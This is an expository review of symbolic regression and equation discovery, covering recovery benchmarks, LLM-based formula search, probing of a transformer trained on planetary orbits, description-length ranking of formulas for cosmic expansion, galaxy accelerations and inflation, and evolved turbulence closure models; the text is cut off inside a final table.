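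The one recovery, of Leavitt's law, is less impressive than it sounds because the program only had to find a straight line. The law relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period, P. The benchmark gives the formula's size as three nodes, which is only possible if log P was already a column in the data. Hubble's law is also a straight line, and the formula found for it is very close to the accepted one.

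There is a likely reason why straight lines did best. Before training, the researchers standardised the data, which means subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A straight line stays a straight line under this treatment. Kepler's law, T = ka^{3/2}, becomes

$$T'=c_1\,(a'+c_2)^{3/2}-c_3,$$

which has nine nodes instead of five and three constants to tune instead of one. The tanh formula has ten nodes. Standardising often helps a program to fit data, but here it also hid the simplicity that was supposed to give the law away.

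Noise complicates the comparison further, since a ranking by R-squared can put a longer formula that fits the noise above the true law.

### What counts as recovery

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ERBench* that benchmarks for equation discovery should measure whether a method recovers the correct equation, not how accurately it predicts. Even testing on data from outside the training range can miss an important difference between equations. At x = 100, for example, x² and x² + log x differ by less than 0.05%, which a little noise would hide.

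They count a formula $\hat f$ as a recovery of f if either

$$f(x)-\hat f(x)=c_0\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{f(x)}{\hat f(x)}=c_1$$

for some constant, with c₁ not zero. The original SRBench used the same rule. It forgives a wrong offset or a wrong scale, but not both together, so the formula with 949 and 21.5 would fail it. Computer algebra can also fail to recognise that two formulas are equal. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore compared it with a numerical check at 1,000 random points, and the two gave the same recovery rates.

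Recovery rates vary widely with the problems. On 40 of the Feynman formulas, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered 96.5% from five samples per input dimension and all of them from 80. The recovery rate on SRBench's scientific data was one in ten, which suggests that a high rate on textbook formulas is weak evidence of how well a program will do on real measurements.

Another difficulty is that language models may have memorised the textbook formulas. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems designed to keep models from relying on recall. Of these, 111 are familiar laws solved for a different variable, as when d = 4.9t² becomes t = √(d/4.9). The other 128 combine known scientific terms with invented ones.

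*L2G-SR* (October 2026) reports accuracy figures for LLM-SR, a method in which a language model proposes the formulas. With an eight-billion-parameter model, LLM-SR was accurate to within 1% on 34% of the rearranged laws and about 21% of the invented problems. Among the invented problems, the figure ranged from 7% in physics to 60% in materials science. Recovery is rarer: *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) tested several methods on the 128 invented problems, and all had single-digit recovery rates. The two papers did not test the same set of methods, so the gap between accuracy and recovery is approximate, and larger models may do much better on both measures.

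LLM-SRBench also defines recovery differently. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) explains that the benchmark replaces every constant with a placeholder and asks a language model, GPT-4o, whether the proposed formula matches the correct one. Under that rule, 949 + 21.5√(x₀x₃x₄) should pass. Recovery rates from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared without checking which differences from the correct formula each one allows.

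### A network that predicts orbits

Neural networks can also predict accurately without learning the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next positions. Its R-squared on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

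The simulated planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the sun's mass and r the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything equivalent, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a new task. The task was to predict the strength of the force on a planet at each moment. They then used PySR to look for a formula connecting the predicted forces with the true masses and distances, and repeated this on five random samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong.

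| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the formulas look like what symbolic regression returns when it finds no simple pattern and fits the scatter. The planets' masses ranged from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's, and over that range the second formula is constant to within a few parts in a million, while the third oscillates hundreds of thousands of times. The main finding still holds, because Newton's law would have been a simple pattern and the predicted forces did not follow it.

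As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple model, which predicts the force by averaging the two most similar training cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples. The data and the PySR settings were therefore good enough to reveal the law, but the control doesn't show that any network could have learned it from positions alone, because the simple model was given the relevant quantities directly. The researchers had also chosen test cases that resembled the training cases, which suits such a model.

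In a small additional test, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given ten force values from each of five solar systems without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models are now well out of date, so the result has little bearing on current models.

### Recovering Newton's law with more built in

An earlier study, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022), did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network. It used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network computed an interaction for each pair of bodies, added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by a number it learned for that body.

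This design contains Newton's second law, since acceleration is force divided by mass. It also contains the third law, because the network computed one interaction per pair and applied it to the two bodies in opposite directions. The researchers rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space was special. They did not supply the masses or how force depends on mass and distance.

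They then ran PySR on the part of the network that computed the interactions. Of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. It predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced that part of the network with the formula and learned the masses again, their average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

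It is tempting to credit the built-in laws for the difference from Vafa and colleagues' result, and Lemos and colleagues say that they could not have succeeded without them. But the two studies differ in other ways too. Lemos and colleagues trained their network on accelerations, which are already forces divided by masses, while Vafa and colleagues trained theirs on positions. Lemos and colleagues also gave their network the logarithms of distance and mass, and Newton's law is especially simple in that form:

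$$\log F=\log G+\log m_1+\log m_2-2\log r.$$

The network only had to learn a sum. A fair test of the built-in laws would be to remove them one at a time and keep everything else the same.

### Replies to the orbit experiment

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network being measured. In their replication they left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On 50 new test sets, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network itself had performed much of the conversion from positions to forces.

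They trace the damage to narrow training data. In the fine-tuning set they reproduced, every star had the same mass, and fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. This may well explain one of Vafa and colleagues' experiments, which used orbits from our own solar system. It explains the five formulas less well, because for those Vafa's group fine-tuned on 9,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

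Internò and colleagues also describe the probe as recovering the inverse-square law. This is generous, because the formula they extracted is 1/r² plus an extra term that depends on r and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. The probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. On simulated supernovae, where the original network predicted badly, the linear probe had an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning reduced this to 18%. The fine-tuned network had presumably learned the new task from scratch, so its lower error was not evidence of what the original network had learned.

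Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a different problem, in how the network represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that its internal map of space was still poor after training. Without a good map, a network can't reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

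They then trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. A network with 100 past positions encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R-squared 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network with only two encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. They call the first solution Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

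Two positions are enough for Newtonian prediction because, for a short time step Δt,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where **a** is the acceleration. Everything on the right except the acceleration is already in the input, so a network with two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict well. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The setting was simpler than the original, with one planet per system and the same sun every time, so the networks did not have to deal with different solar masses.

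The Keplerian networks predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A practitioner who chose between these networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents force less accurately. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian solution by restricting the input, which made predictions less accurate.

None of these tests shows how a network makes its predictions. Fine-tuning shows how it extrapolates after more training, which is what matters to anyone who plans to adapt it to new tasks. A linear probe shows that a quantity can be read from the activations, but the network may not use that quantity, and the probe finds only what researchers think to look for. Vafa and colleagues' network could therefore contain a fair estimate of the force and still not use it when fine-tuned. A more direct test would be to change the encoded force without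 altering the rest of the network and see whether the next predicted position moves by the amount Newton's law predicts.

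## Fits to astronomical data whose law is in doubt

Real measurements seldom come with an agreed formula for checking a search's result. If a program returns a formula that looks wrong, the search may have missed a better one, the score may reward the wrong thing, or the data may be too weak to identify the law. Exhaustive symbolic regression removes the first possibility for short formulas by scoring every one of them. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reviews three uses of this method in astronomy.

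### Scoring every short formula

The method comes from *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022). The program generates every tree shape with a given number of nodes and fills the nodes with every permitted combination of operators, variables and constants. It then groups duplicates, such as θx and x/θ, which describe the same set of lines, and fits the constants in each distinct formula to the data. With one variable, adjustable constants and six operators, there are 5.2 million formulas of up to ten nodes, of which 134,234 are distinct.

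The method uses no population or selection, although an evolutionary program could use the same score as its fitness function. Its guarantee covers only formulas with up to about ten nodes and one variable, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with length. The user still chooses the operators, and the tuning of constants can occasionally fail.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the program on 100,000 noiseless points from the normal distribution's bell curve, using an operator list that included powers but not the exponential function. At seven nodes it found

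$$y = 0.3989\times 0.6065^{\,x^2}.$$

The constants are 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, so this is the exact curve. PySR and a commercial program, DataModeler, missed it, and their results were the same after ten hours on 24 processor cores as after five. Of the five rival programs in Desmond's review, only the evolutionary program Operon found the curve, in a longer form with eleven nodes.

The test shows that a search can settle on a poor formula when a perfect one with seven nodes exists, and that running it longer may not help. It is weaker evidence for Desmond's broader conclusion that most programs fail even on very simple problems, because it used only one data set and the method's own developers ran the rival programs with mostly default settings. PySR also recovered nearly all of the textbook formulas in a benchmark described earlier.

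### Description length

A complete list of formulas still has to be ranked. Bartlett and colleagues object that PySR's rule of looking for a rapid drop in error along the Pareto front has little basis in information theory. The rule also excludes formulas off the front, and the true law may be among them.

Description length treats a formula as a way to compress data. Imagine sending someone the formula and then its errors, so that they can rebuild the measurements. The best formula makes the whole message shortest. With natural logarithms, the unit of length is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and the total is

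$$L=-\log\hat{\mathcal L}+k\log n+\sum_j\log c_j+\sum_i\left(\log|\hat\theta_i|+\tfrac12\log I_i-\tfrac12\log 3\right).$$

The first term penalizes errors. $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the formula with its best-fitting constants.

The second term is the number of nats needed to encode the formula's structure. Each of the formula's k nodes holds one of n distinct symbols, which allows $n^k$ arrangements. The falling-body law 4.9t² has five nodes and three distinct symbols (×, t and a constant), so its structure takes 5 log 3, or 5.5 nats. The third term covers whole numbers $c_j$ that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2x when it rewrites x + x.

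The last sum is the cost of the adjustable constants. Sending a constant θ in steps of size Δ takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus log 2 for its sign. Larger steps shorten the message but worsen the fit, by $I\Delta^2/24$ on average, where the Fisher information I measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value. The cheapest compromise is Δ = √(12/I), which gives the terms in the bracket. A constant that needs fine tuning therefore costs more. (The formula leaves out the rounding loss itself, which is half a nat per constant at this step size.)

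This is close to Bayesian model comparison, which multiplies a formula's prior probability by its average likelihood over the possible values of its constants. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, showed that description length approximates the negative logarithm of that product if a formula's prior probability is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n^k\prod_j c_j}.$$

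A difference of d nats between two formulas then corresponds to odds of $e^d$ to 1.

Accuracy and simplicity now have a common unit, so practitioners don't have to choose a point on the Pareto front by eye. They still make part of that choice when they set the prior and the list of operators. Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal inflationary potentials*, point out that tanh(φ) has two nodes if tanh is on the list and 13 if the program must build it from exponentials.

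### The expansion of the universe

Light from a distant galaxy stretches as the universe expands, and its redshift z measures by how much. In standard cosmology, the expansion rate H follows the Friedmann equation,

$$H^2=\theta_0+\theta_1(1+z)^3,$$

where the first term comes from dark energy and the second from matter. Bartlett and colleagues scored every formula of up to ten nodes on two data sets. One had 32 measurements from cosmic chronometers, which are galaxies whose ageing stars serve as clocks. The other had 1,590 supernovae, whose brightness indicates their distance. The Friedmann equation lost to 38 formulas on the chronometers and 36 on the supernovae. The table compares it with the winners, with x standing for 1 + z and costs in nats.

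| Data | Formula for H² | Errors | Structure | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronometers | θ₀x² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Chronometers | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (Friedmann) | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae | θ₀xˣ | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| Supernovae | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (Friedmann) | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

The totals correspond to odds of 1,240 to 1 and 136 to 1 against the Friedmann equation, although it fits better in both cases. Without the structure column, the two chronometer formulas score almost the same, and the Friedmann equation scores slightly better on the supernovae. The odds against it therefore come almost entirely from the prior on structure. That prior penalizes xˣ only lightly because it uses few symbols, although such expressions rarely appear in physics.

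The supernova winner also behaves like the Friedmann equation over most of the data. For small z,

$$x^x = 1+z+z^2+\tfrac12 z^3+\dots$$

while the Friedmann equation, divided by today's value of H², is

$$1+3\Omega z+3\Omega z^2+\Omega z^3.$$

Here Ω is matter's share of the universe's energy, about 0.315, so 3Ω is close to 1. With the fitted constants, the two expansion rates differ by about 1% at z = 0.5, 10% at z = 1 and 67% at z = 2. Most of the data lie below z = 1.

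Desmond extends this explanation to the top-ranked formula for the chronometer data, but (1 + z)² expands to 1 + 2z + z², which doesn't match. The formula gives an expansion rate today about 9% below that of the Friedmann fit. It probably does well because the chronometer measurements have errors of about 20%.

Bartlett and colleagues simulated chronometer measurements that followed the Friedmann equation to find out how many the score would need to rank that equation first. It needed about 1,000 measurements with 20% errors, a few hundred with 10% errors, and ten with 5% errors. They scaled these figures down from one very large sample, so chance could still keep the equation from ranking first in a real set of ten. With 32 measurements and 20% errors, the Friedmann equation would be expected to rank below another equation even if it were exactly true.

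### Accelerations in galaxies

Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter. Modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, instead changes the law of gravity or inertia at very low accelerations. If $g_{bar}$ is the acceleration that visible matter should produce and $g_{obs}$ is the actual one, MOND requires

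$$g_{obs}=g_{bar}\ \text{(high accelerations)},\qquad g_{obs}=\sqrt{g_0\,g_{bar}}\ \text{(low accelerations)},$$

where $g_0$ is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope is therefore 1 at the high end and ½ at the low end.

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, scored 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes on 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. With x for $g_{bar}$ and both accelerations in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², the winner was

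$$g_{obs}=0.84\left(|x-0.02|^{0.38}+x\right).$$

As x falls to zero, this formula levels off at about 0.19, whereas MOND requires it to fall to zero. It beats a standard MOND formula by 58 nats because it fits much better, whereas the winners for cosmic expansion owed their place to simplicity. Only one of the ten best formulas has a slope of ½ in the low limit, and that one grows faster than any power of x at the high end, so none of the ten meets the requirements at both ends.

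It also behaves strangely within the range of the data. Its first term vanishes at x = 0.02, so the predicted acceleration falls from about 0.16 at the lowest measured x to below 0.02, then returns to 0.17 by x = 0.03. The top six formulas all have a sharp kink there. Desmond and colleagues checked that outlying points were not responsible, and they suspect that the nine-node limit is, since a kink is the simplest way to change a slope abruptly.

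They saw no principled reason to exclude formulas with a kink, but a physicist looking for a smooth law surely has one. The best formula without a kink ranked seventh. It has the correct high limit and a low-end slope of 0.52, close to what MOND requires. A smoothness condition in the score would have made the result look much more favourable to MOND.

### The same test on galaxies with a known law

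Desmond and colleagues then repeated the analysis on simulated galaxies that obeyed MOND. They generated the data from

$$g_{obs}=\frac{g_{bar}}{1-e^{-\sqrt{g_{bar}/g_0}}},$$

which has both of the required limits. The simulated measurements had the same number of points, range and uncertainties as the real ones. To reduce the effect of chance, they scored ten simulated data sets together and scaled the result to the size of one.

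On data generated from a MOND law, fifteen formulas scored better than that law, the best of them by 6.3 nats. Only two of the top ten had a slope of ½ in the low-acceleration limit. The method usually misses this limit even when MOND is true, so its failure to find the limit in the real data is very weak evidence against MOND.

The search scored all the short formulas, so it is not the problem. At low accelerations, the main problem is the range of the data. All ten of the best formulas have a slope of about ½ at the lowest measured acceleration and differ only below it, where there are no data to score them on. Their scores are nearly tied, like those of the formulas in the mathematical section that agree at every data point.

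At high accelerations, the score itself looks faulty. The winner on the simulated data was

$$g_{obs}=0.009+0.63x+\sqrt{x}.$$

This fit agrees with the true law to within 1% between x = 0.1 and x = 1. It is 10% too low by x = 10 and 25% too low at x = 65, the top of the measured range. Yet its log-likelihood is higher than the true law's by 4.1 nats per data set, or 41 nats over all ten.

Chance is unlikely to explain the failure, because an extra constant typically gains about half a nat by fitting noise, and picking the best of many similar curves should add only a little more. If the likelihood described the simulated errors correctly, the true law would have the best likelihood on average. Desmond and colleagues use an approximation to account for errors in $g_{bar}$, and they report that it slightly biases the constants. They also note that more measurements of the same kind would not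 bring the true law to the top. In the chronometer test, the true law did rise to the top with more measurements, as one would expect if the only problem were too little data. Rescoring both formulas with a more exact likelihood would show how much of the failure comes from the approximation.

A second simulation added an effect that MOND predicts, in which the gravity of neighbouring matter changes the motions inside a galaxy. The true formula now had 59 nodes, and its structure alone added a penalty of 140 nats. It fitted almost as well as the top-ranked formula, but its total score was 130 nats worse. The scoring is based on the assumption that a true law is probably short when written as a formula in $g_{bar}$, but this law is long in that form.

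The simulations were simpler than the real data. They treated all errors as independent, although a wrong estimate of a galaxy's mass shifts all of its points together. Every formula also fitted the simulations much better than it fitted the real measurements. The control therefore shows that the fitted limits are unreliable, but not that MOND could produce the real data, including whatever caused the kink.

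### A potential for inflation

Inflation is a proposed burst of accelerated expansion just after the Big Bang. In its simplest versions, a field φ drives the expansion as it rolls slowly down a potential V(φ), and the aim is to find V. The data consist of only three numbers: the strength of the early universe's density ripples, a spectral index $n_s$ that describes how this strength varies with scale, and an upper limit on r, the relative strength of gravitational waves. With φ in natural units, theory gives

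$$r=8\left(\frac{V'}{V}\right)^2,\qquad n_s-1=-3\left(\frac{V'}{V}\right)^2+2\,\frac{V''}{V},$$

both calculated at the point where space has still to grow by a factor of $e^{60}$. The three numbers therefore constrain little more than the height, slope and curvature of V at one point, and a great many curves can match them.

Sousa and colleagues scored all potentials of up to eight or nine nodes, using two lists of operators. The same potential scored best with both lists. The table compares it with a leading theoretical model by Alexei Starobinsky and with the simple quadratic potential.

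| Potential | Errors | Structure | Constants | Total | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) | −12.65 | 6.59 | 0 | −6.06 | 0.002 |
| θ₀(1 − exp(−√(2/3) φ))² (Starobinsky) | −12.63 | 17.51 | 0.69 | 5.57 | 0.003 |
| θ₀φ² | 31.82 | 5.55 | 0.69 | 38.06 | 0.132 |

The data count against the quadratic potential, whose r is far above the measured upper limit of 0.028. But Starobinsky's model fits to within 0.02 nats of the winner and ranks lower because its expression is longer. It came 1,272nd on one of the lists. Desmond takes such rankings as proof that symbolic regression is needed to find the best functions, but they are better evidence of how strongly the structural term affects the order when there are only three measurements. Sousa and colleagues point out that Starobinsky's model is arguably simpler in its original form, which adds a single squared term to the equations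 of gravity.

The winner has no adjustable constants partly by luck. Sousa and colleagues expressed potentials in units of a billionth of the natural scale, and the nested exponential levels off at $e^{-e}$, or 0.066, which is about the right height in those units. In most other units, it would need a constant to set its height. Its total under the same scoring rules would then be about −2.3, and it would lose to θ₀exp(−exp(φ)), which scored −5.16.

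### Priors learned from published formulas

No published theory of inflation resembles the nested exponential. Bartlett and colleagues replaced the structural prior with one learned from existing equations, to favour more plausible formulas. Their program reads each equation in a training set as a tree and counts how often each operator appears beneath another. If a combination never appears, the program "backs off" to the frequency of a shorter one, so a new formula never gets a probability of zero. The expressions sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) have the same nodes, so the structural prior gives them the same probability. A prior learned from physics should make the first more probable, because nested sines are rare in physics.

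For inflation, Sousa and colleagues trained the prior on published potentials, 45 for one operator list and 58 for the other. The winners changed to

$$V=\theta_0\left(\theta_1+(\log\phi)^2\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V=\theta_0\,\phi^{\theta_1/\phi}.$$

The first resembles potentials from early work on supersymmetry, but with its fitted constants it falls without limit as φ grows, so the theory would be unstable without further corrections. The prior reflects the form of published potentials, which is only loosely related to whether they make physical sense. The second is still an odd nested function, so the training set did not restrict the results to known theories.

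For the supernova data, Bartlett and colleagues used a prior trained on 161 scientific equations. The xˣ formulas dropped out of the top four, and the Friedmann equation rose to fourth, 1.7 nats behind the top formula, (2x² + 1)/θ₀. The training set did not include the Friedmann equation, but its form, a constant plus a power, is common in physics.

The learned prior did less well on problems with a known answer. In tests on five formulas with heavy noise, ordinary description length recovered the correct formula more reliably for three, the two methods did about equally well for one, and the learned prior needed less data only for 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)). Desmond's summary that the prior performs well on a variety of benchmarks is too generous. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, notes that the prior's developers tested it only for choosing among a limited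 list of formulas and calls for more experiments.

A prior learned from past theories favours familiar ideas, which is a serious drawback if the question is whether a familiar theory is right. The Friedmann equation rose to fourth place without any change in the data or in its fit, so the rise is not new evidence for it. Published potentials also reflect what theorists found fashionable or easy to calculate with, and a sample of 45 is small.

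The structural prior is not neutral either, since it ranked xˣ first. Any ranking of formulas that fit about equally well depends on a prior. This one is a separate term, so researchers can replace it without refitting the formulas. The choice of prior matters little if several reasonable priors rank the same formula first, but if the top formula changes, as it did for inflation, the data haven't settled the question. More data reduces the influence of any fixed prior, because the error term grows with the number of measurements and the prior does not.

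A harder test of the objection would be to train the prior only on equations published before a surprising discovery, such as Planck's radiation law, and then measure how much data it takes for the new law to rank first.

### What better data would have to cover

New measurements of cosmic expansion would be most useful at redshifts above 1, where the leading formulas diverge. The simulations suggest that reducing the errors on chronometers in the present redshift range would help more than adding galaxies.

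For galaxies, the measurements would have to extend beyond both ends of the present acceleration range, 8.3 × 10⁻¹³ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ m/s². For lower accelerations, Desmond and colleagues suggest using dwarf galaxies and weak gravitational lensing (slight distortions in the images of background galaxies). For higher ones, they suggest the centres of massive elliptical galaxies, along with galaxy groups and clusters. Early results at low accelerations conflict, since lensing indicates a slope of about ½ while data from some dwarf galaxies suggest a slope near zero. Fits to a wider range would also need a more exact likelihood, or they could have the same bias as the simulated fits.

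Inflation is the hardest case. The Simons Observatory, a set of telescopes in Chile, should be able to detect r or limit it to below about 0.003, which would test the potentials that predict an r near 0.01. But the nested exponential and Starobinsky's model both predict a spectral index of 0.9678, with r values of 0.002 and 0.003 respectively, so the new limit would hardly separate them. Sousa and colleagues propose simulating data from a chosen potential to find how precise the measurements would need to be, but they did not run that test.

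## Evolved turbulence models tested inside flow simulations

Researchers who evolve formulas for turbulence can get far better data than astronomers can, because a detailed enough simulation gives the velocity at every point in a flow. But the formula has to work inside a flow solver that needs less computation, and it can match the detailed data and still make that solver predict the wrong flow.

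### Why averaged equations need a closure model

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. A direct numerical simulation solves them down to the smallest eddies. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning-augmented Reynolds-averaged and Large Eddy Simulation Models of Turbulence*, Duraisamy (2020) expected that simulating aircraft wings and gas turbines this way would take too much computation to be practical for decades. Engineers usually solve the Reynolds-averaged equations instead, which contain only the mean velocity and pressure.

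Averaging creates a new unknown because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose the velocity along a channel alternates between 9 and 11 m/s, and the velocity across it is −1 m/s when the flow is slower and 1 m/s when it is faster. The average velocities are 10 and 0 m/s, so their product is 0, but the product of the two velocities at each moment alternates between −9 and 11, which averages 1. Because faster fluid moves one way and slower fluid the other, the fluctuations transfer momentum across the channel even though the average velocity across it is 0.

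If $u_i$ is the fluctuation in direction i, the Reynolds stress is

$$\tau_{ij}=\rho\,\overline{u_iu_j},$$

where ρ is the density and the bar means an average. It is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix at every point of the flow. The averaged equations are exact, but they contain this stress without determining it. A closure model is a formula that estimates it from quantities the solver does have. The most common one is the Boussinesq approximation,

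$$\tau_{ij}=\tfrac23\rho k\,\delta_{ij}-2\mu_t S_{ij}.$$

Here k is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit mass, $S_{ij}$ is the rate at which the mean flow deforms the fluid, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The eddy viscosity $\mu_t$ treats turbulence as if it made the fluid thicker. The approximation works poorly where a flow separates from a surface or curves sharply.

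### Evolving the formula

*Gene Expression Programming* (Ferreira, 2001) introduced the method of the same name, which evolves strings of symbols and decodes them into trees. Each string, called a gene, has a head that can contain operators, variables and constants, and a tail that can contain only variables and constants. If the head has h symbols and no operator takes more than n arguments, the tail has h(n − 1) + 1 symbols. This gives every operator enough arguments, so every gene is a valid formula (*Evolutionary Computation in High Energy Physics*, 2008).

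With h = 3 and n = 2, for example, a gene could have the head +, ×, I₁ and the tail 2, I₂, I₁, 3. The program fills the tree one level at a time, with + at the root, × and I₁ below it, and 2 and I₂ below the ×. This gives 2I₂ + I₁ and leaves the last two symbols unused. If a mutation changes the third symbol to ×, those two symbols become its inputs and the formula becomes 2I₂ + 3I₁.

Zhao, Akolekar and colleagues (2020), in *RANS Turbulence Model Development using CFD-Driven Machine Learning*, used this method to add a correction to the Boussinesq approximation:

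$$2\rho k\left[f_1V^1+f_2V^2+f_3V^3\right],$$

$$V^1=s,\qquad V^2=sw-ws,\qquad V^3=s^2-\tfrac13\mathrm{tr}(s^2)\,\mathbf 1.$$

The matrices s and w are the mean flow's rates of deformation and rotation, each multiplied by a time scale for the turbulence. Only the coefficients f₁, f₂ and f₃ evolve, as functions of I₁ = tr(s²) and I₂ = tr(w²), while the matrices stay fixed. The physical stress each candidate predicts therefore doesn't depend on how the user orients the coordinate axes.

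### Frozen training and solver-in-the-loop training

Frozen training scores a formula by its agreement with stresses from a detailed simulation. If a is the stress without its $\tfrac23\rho k\,\delta_{ij}$ part, the cost is

$$J_{\text{frozen}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{|a_{ij}^{\text{detailed}}-a_{ij}^{\text{model}}|}{|a_{ij}^{\text{detailed}}|}$$

over N points, and lower is better. The formula's inputs also come from the detailed simulation and never change during training, hence "frozen".

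Solver-in-the-loop training instead puts each candidate into the flow solver, runs the solver until the flow settles, and scores that flow. Zhao and colleagues wanted to predict the wake behind a turbine blade, a band of air that has lost energy and then meets the next row of blades. At position y across the wake, they measured the loss as

$$\ell(y)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p(y)}{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}},$$

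where $p_{\text{in}}$ and p(y) are total pressures at the inlet and in the wake, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the static pressure at the outlet. The cost is

$$J_{\text{solver}}=\sum_{x_1,x_2}\frac1L\int_0^L\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{detailed}}(y)-\ell_{\text{model}}(y)}{\max\ell_{\text{detailed}}}\right)^2dy,$$

summed over two positions, 15% and 25% of the blade's axial length behind it. L is the width of the region. If the solver fails to converge, the candidate gets an infinite or extremely large cost.

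Training with this score requires only two loss profiles, whereas frozen training requires the stress throughout the wake, which experiments rarely provide. But training with the score took about 1,000 processor hours, even though Zhao and colleagues started each solver run from the Boussinesq solution to save time.

### What each score produced in the turbine wake

The Boussinesq model predicted a wake that was too narrow, with too much loss at its centre. A formula from frozen training reduced the peak loss, and the formula from solver-in-the-loop training came closer to the detailed simulation in both peak loss and width. Its advantage held along the wake, except very close to the blade.

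The largest terms explain much of the difference. The frozen formula has f₁ ≈ −1.334 and the other has f₁ ≈ −2.57. Since $\mu_tS=\rho k V^1$, these terms turn $-2\mu_tS$ into

$$-2\mu_t(1+1.334)\,S\qquad\text{and}\qquad -2\mu_t(1+2.57)\,S.$$

Diffusion therefore rises by about 133% with the frozen formula and 257% with the other. More diffusion mixes the wake into the surrounding air faster, which lowers and widens it.

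The frozen formula also has 18 fitted constants, including one in the term 90.6 I₁I₂V². That term grows as the sixth power of the turbulence time scale, so it becomes 64 times as large if the solver's time scale is twice the one in the detailed simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that such terms make the solver less stable, and that few of them survived when the solver was part of the score.

The comparison somewhat favours solver-in-the-loop training because Zhao and colleagues tested the formulas only on the turbine that supplied the training data, and judged them by wake loss, which only the solver-in-the-loop formula had been trained to match. The frozen formula came from earlier work, and they give no figure for how closely it fits the stresses. They say only that frozen training generally gives accurate stresses when the inputs come from detailed data.

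The frozen cost also weights errors poorly. It divides by the true stress, so an error of 0.002 counts a hundred times as much where the true value is 0.001 as where it is 0.1. If the earlier work used this cost, a better-weighted frozen score might have narrowed the gap.

The solver-trained formula predicted the wake much better than the Boussinesq model did on three other turbine flows with different blade shapes and speeds. Those tests did not include the frozen formula.

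### Why nearly exact stresses can give a poor flow

Instead of using the formula, researchers can put the stresses from a direct simulation into the averaged equations. *RANS Equations with Explicit Data-Driven Reynolds Stress Closure Can Be Ill-Conditioned* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) repeats an earlier test of this kind on flow between two flat plates. The friction Reynolds number in the table rises as viscosity becomes less important.

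| Friction Reynolds number | Largest stress error | Average velocity error | Largest velocity error |
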